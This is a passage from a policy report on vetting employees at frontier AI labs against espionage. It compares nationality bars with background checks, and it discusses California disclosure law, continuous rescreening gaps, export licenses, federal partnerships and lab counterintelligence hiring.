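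New employees also need work to do while the lab vets them. Federal agencies can let people start before the investigation is complete, according to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. A lab could do the same but limit new hires to released models until they pass vetting.

Whether vetting the middle tier would work better than a nationality bar depends on how accurate the vetting is. At the spy rates assumed earlier for this lab, 950 people chosen at random would include, on average, 114 Chinese nationals and 1.1 spies. The table compares barring those 114 people with two versions of the vetting, both of which wrongly reject 2 percent of honest staff.

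| Rule for the middle tier | Expected spies removed | Innocent people excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Bar Chinese nationals | 0.57 | 113 |
| Vetting that catches half of spies | 0.56 | 19 |
| Vetting that catches a tenth of spies | 0.11 | 19 |

The better check removes about as many spies as the nationality bar and excludes a sixth as many innocent people. The worse check also excludes few people, but it removes only a fifth as many spies. No lab has published figures showing which check is closer to its own vetting.

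### Contacts that stand in for nationality

Almost everyone who grew up in China has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, such as their parents. If the lab refused everyone with such contacts, it would reject nearly all the Chinese nationals in the middle tier, as well as many naturalized Americans. The contacts test would then exclude more people than a nationality bar, and could lead to a claim of national-origin discrimination. Akin Gump lists "continued citizenship or allegiance" among the contacts that count under the ITAR test.

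A lab can reduce this problem by treating a contact as a reason to ask more questions. Weekly calls to a mother in Nanjing are weak evidence that an engineer would steal, but an undeclared salary from a research institute there is a serious warning sign. The lab should ask everyone in the tier the same questions, because an American with an undeclared job abroad is also a risk. It could then compare refusal rates by birthplace. If it refused most Chinese-born applicants and almost nobody else, it would need to check whether its reviewers were relying on anything beyond family ties.

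Someone also has to decide the doubtful cases. Under ITAR, the State Department can clear an employee whose contacts raise a presumption of risk. If a lab applied the test without the State Department, its own staff would have to decide, and they may find it safer to refuse.

### California's disclosure law

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies to background reports employers get from outside investigators. According to Just Security, the employer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and supply the report if the candidate asks.

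Tom Lyons, who works against economic espionage at the nonpartisan 2430 Group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A foreign agent who read one would learn what the investigators had found and missed.

But the right to a copy of the report also protects honest candidates from mistakes. An investigator could, for example, confuse the two AI researchers named Yao Shunyu and attribute one's job at Tencent to the other, who would have little chance to correct the error if the report stayed secret.

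Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation on access. They also suggest that Congress could override the state's procedural rules for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would need a substitute for the candidate's copy, such as a reviewer outside the lab who can see the evidence and hear the candidate's explanation. A lab is unlikely to ignore a federal warning about an engineer, even without knowing the reason.

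### People recruited after the check

Vetting at hiring cannot detect recruitment that happens later. *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, fake consulting companies persuaded U.S. officials to sell sensitive government information. The websites targeted people with security clearances, whom the government had already investigated.

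Federal agencies address this with continuous vetting, which routinely checks for new information about people already in their jobs. Thiergart and colleagues would also rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. An employee recruited as a thief at a random point between checks would have an average of nine months until the next one at the lowest level, and six and a half at the highest. Both are longer than the roughly three months by which the best free models trailed the frontier in December 2026, so the thief could copy a model and use up most of its advantage before being rescreened.

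Between vetting checks, two-person authorization and egress limits have to protect the weights. Protecting research secrets depends more on people noticing and reporting an approach. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), says an approach rarely starts with a request for secrets. It may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and the warning signs include a relationship that develops unusually fast and requests to meet influential colleagues. Executives need the same training and checks because they often know about many projects.

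A review of foreign contacts also misses people who steal because of a grievance. The U.S. government's catalog of security controls, quoted in the SL5 draft, cites evidence that disgruntled behavior and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. The catalog recommends using personnel records to guide monitoring but warns that this could raise significant privacy concerns. Thiergart and colleagues do not know how much monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois privacy laws.

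### Chinese nationals who still need licenses

Passing the lab's check does not replace an export license. A Chinese engineer on a visa would still need a license for technology that the Commerce Department controls for export to China, and almost certainly could not get one for ITAR technical data.

Khawam and Schnabel propose keeping these employees out of weapons-related tests while still letting them work with the model. This would affect far fewer people than a license requirement for the model. If half of the 114 Chinese nationals in the hypothetical laboratory's middle tier are on visas, the license requirement would affect 57 people. If 60 of the tier's 950 members run weapons-related tests, and Chinese nationals on visas are as common among them as in the rest of the tier, the exclusion from those tests would affect about four.

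The smaller number depends on the government continuing to treat the model and its answers separately. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required licenses for access to two Anthropic models, regardless of what a person wanted to ask them. Under such an order, even a thoroughly vetted visa holder would lose access until the department granted a license or an exemption.

### What the government and the labs have adopted

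The federal government has offered to help with vetting but has not required it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in early June, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting," sharing intelligence on threats and testing the companies' defenses. The memorandum does not specify which employees the agencies would vet, or whether they would accept noncitizens.

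The deadline passed in early October. In December the NSA said it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence services that target "their models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The NSA did not mention vetting in the statement.

A lab may also hesitate to give the government its personnel files. In March the Pentagon cited Anthropic's Chinese employees in court as a reason to distrust the company, and information from vetting could support a similar argument. An agreement that limited what agencies could do with the files would make the offer easier to accept.

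Slow background checks may be less of an obstacle than they were. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that an official at the agency that runs most federal background checks said AI was cutting them from "months to hours." That is the agency's own account, and faster processing would not help much with foreign records that investigators cannot get.

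The labs have meanwhile hired more investigators of their own. Ma cites counts that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs:

| Company | Counterintelligence hires in 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The counts show the companies are spending more on the problem, though some of the increase may reflect their growth. Anthropic's 33 hires would be more than enough to do the vetting in the hypothetical laboratory, but the category also covers other work, such as tracking outside threats.

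*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited from U.S. intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. The company told the newspaper that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that people have applied for jobs under false identities, so even the quick check for general staff has to verify an applicant's identity.

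In Congress, a bipartisan package of four bills from Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner addresses Chinese espionage but does not set vetting rules for lab employees. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) reports that the bills, introduced in August, would:

- require annual reports on China's AI capabilities
- give the government ten years instead of five to bring export-control cases
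- order a review of whether U.S. affiliates of restricted foreign companies can get products that their parents cannot
- let the Commerce Department's export bureau hire up to 25 outside specialists at a time

The bureau could help foreign employees at AI labs by assigning some of the extra specialists to license applications. The longer deadline would help prosecutors with thefts that take years to discover.
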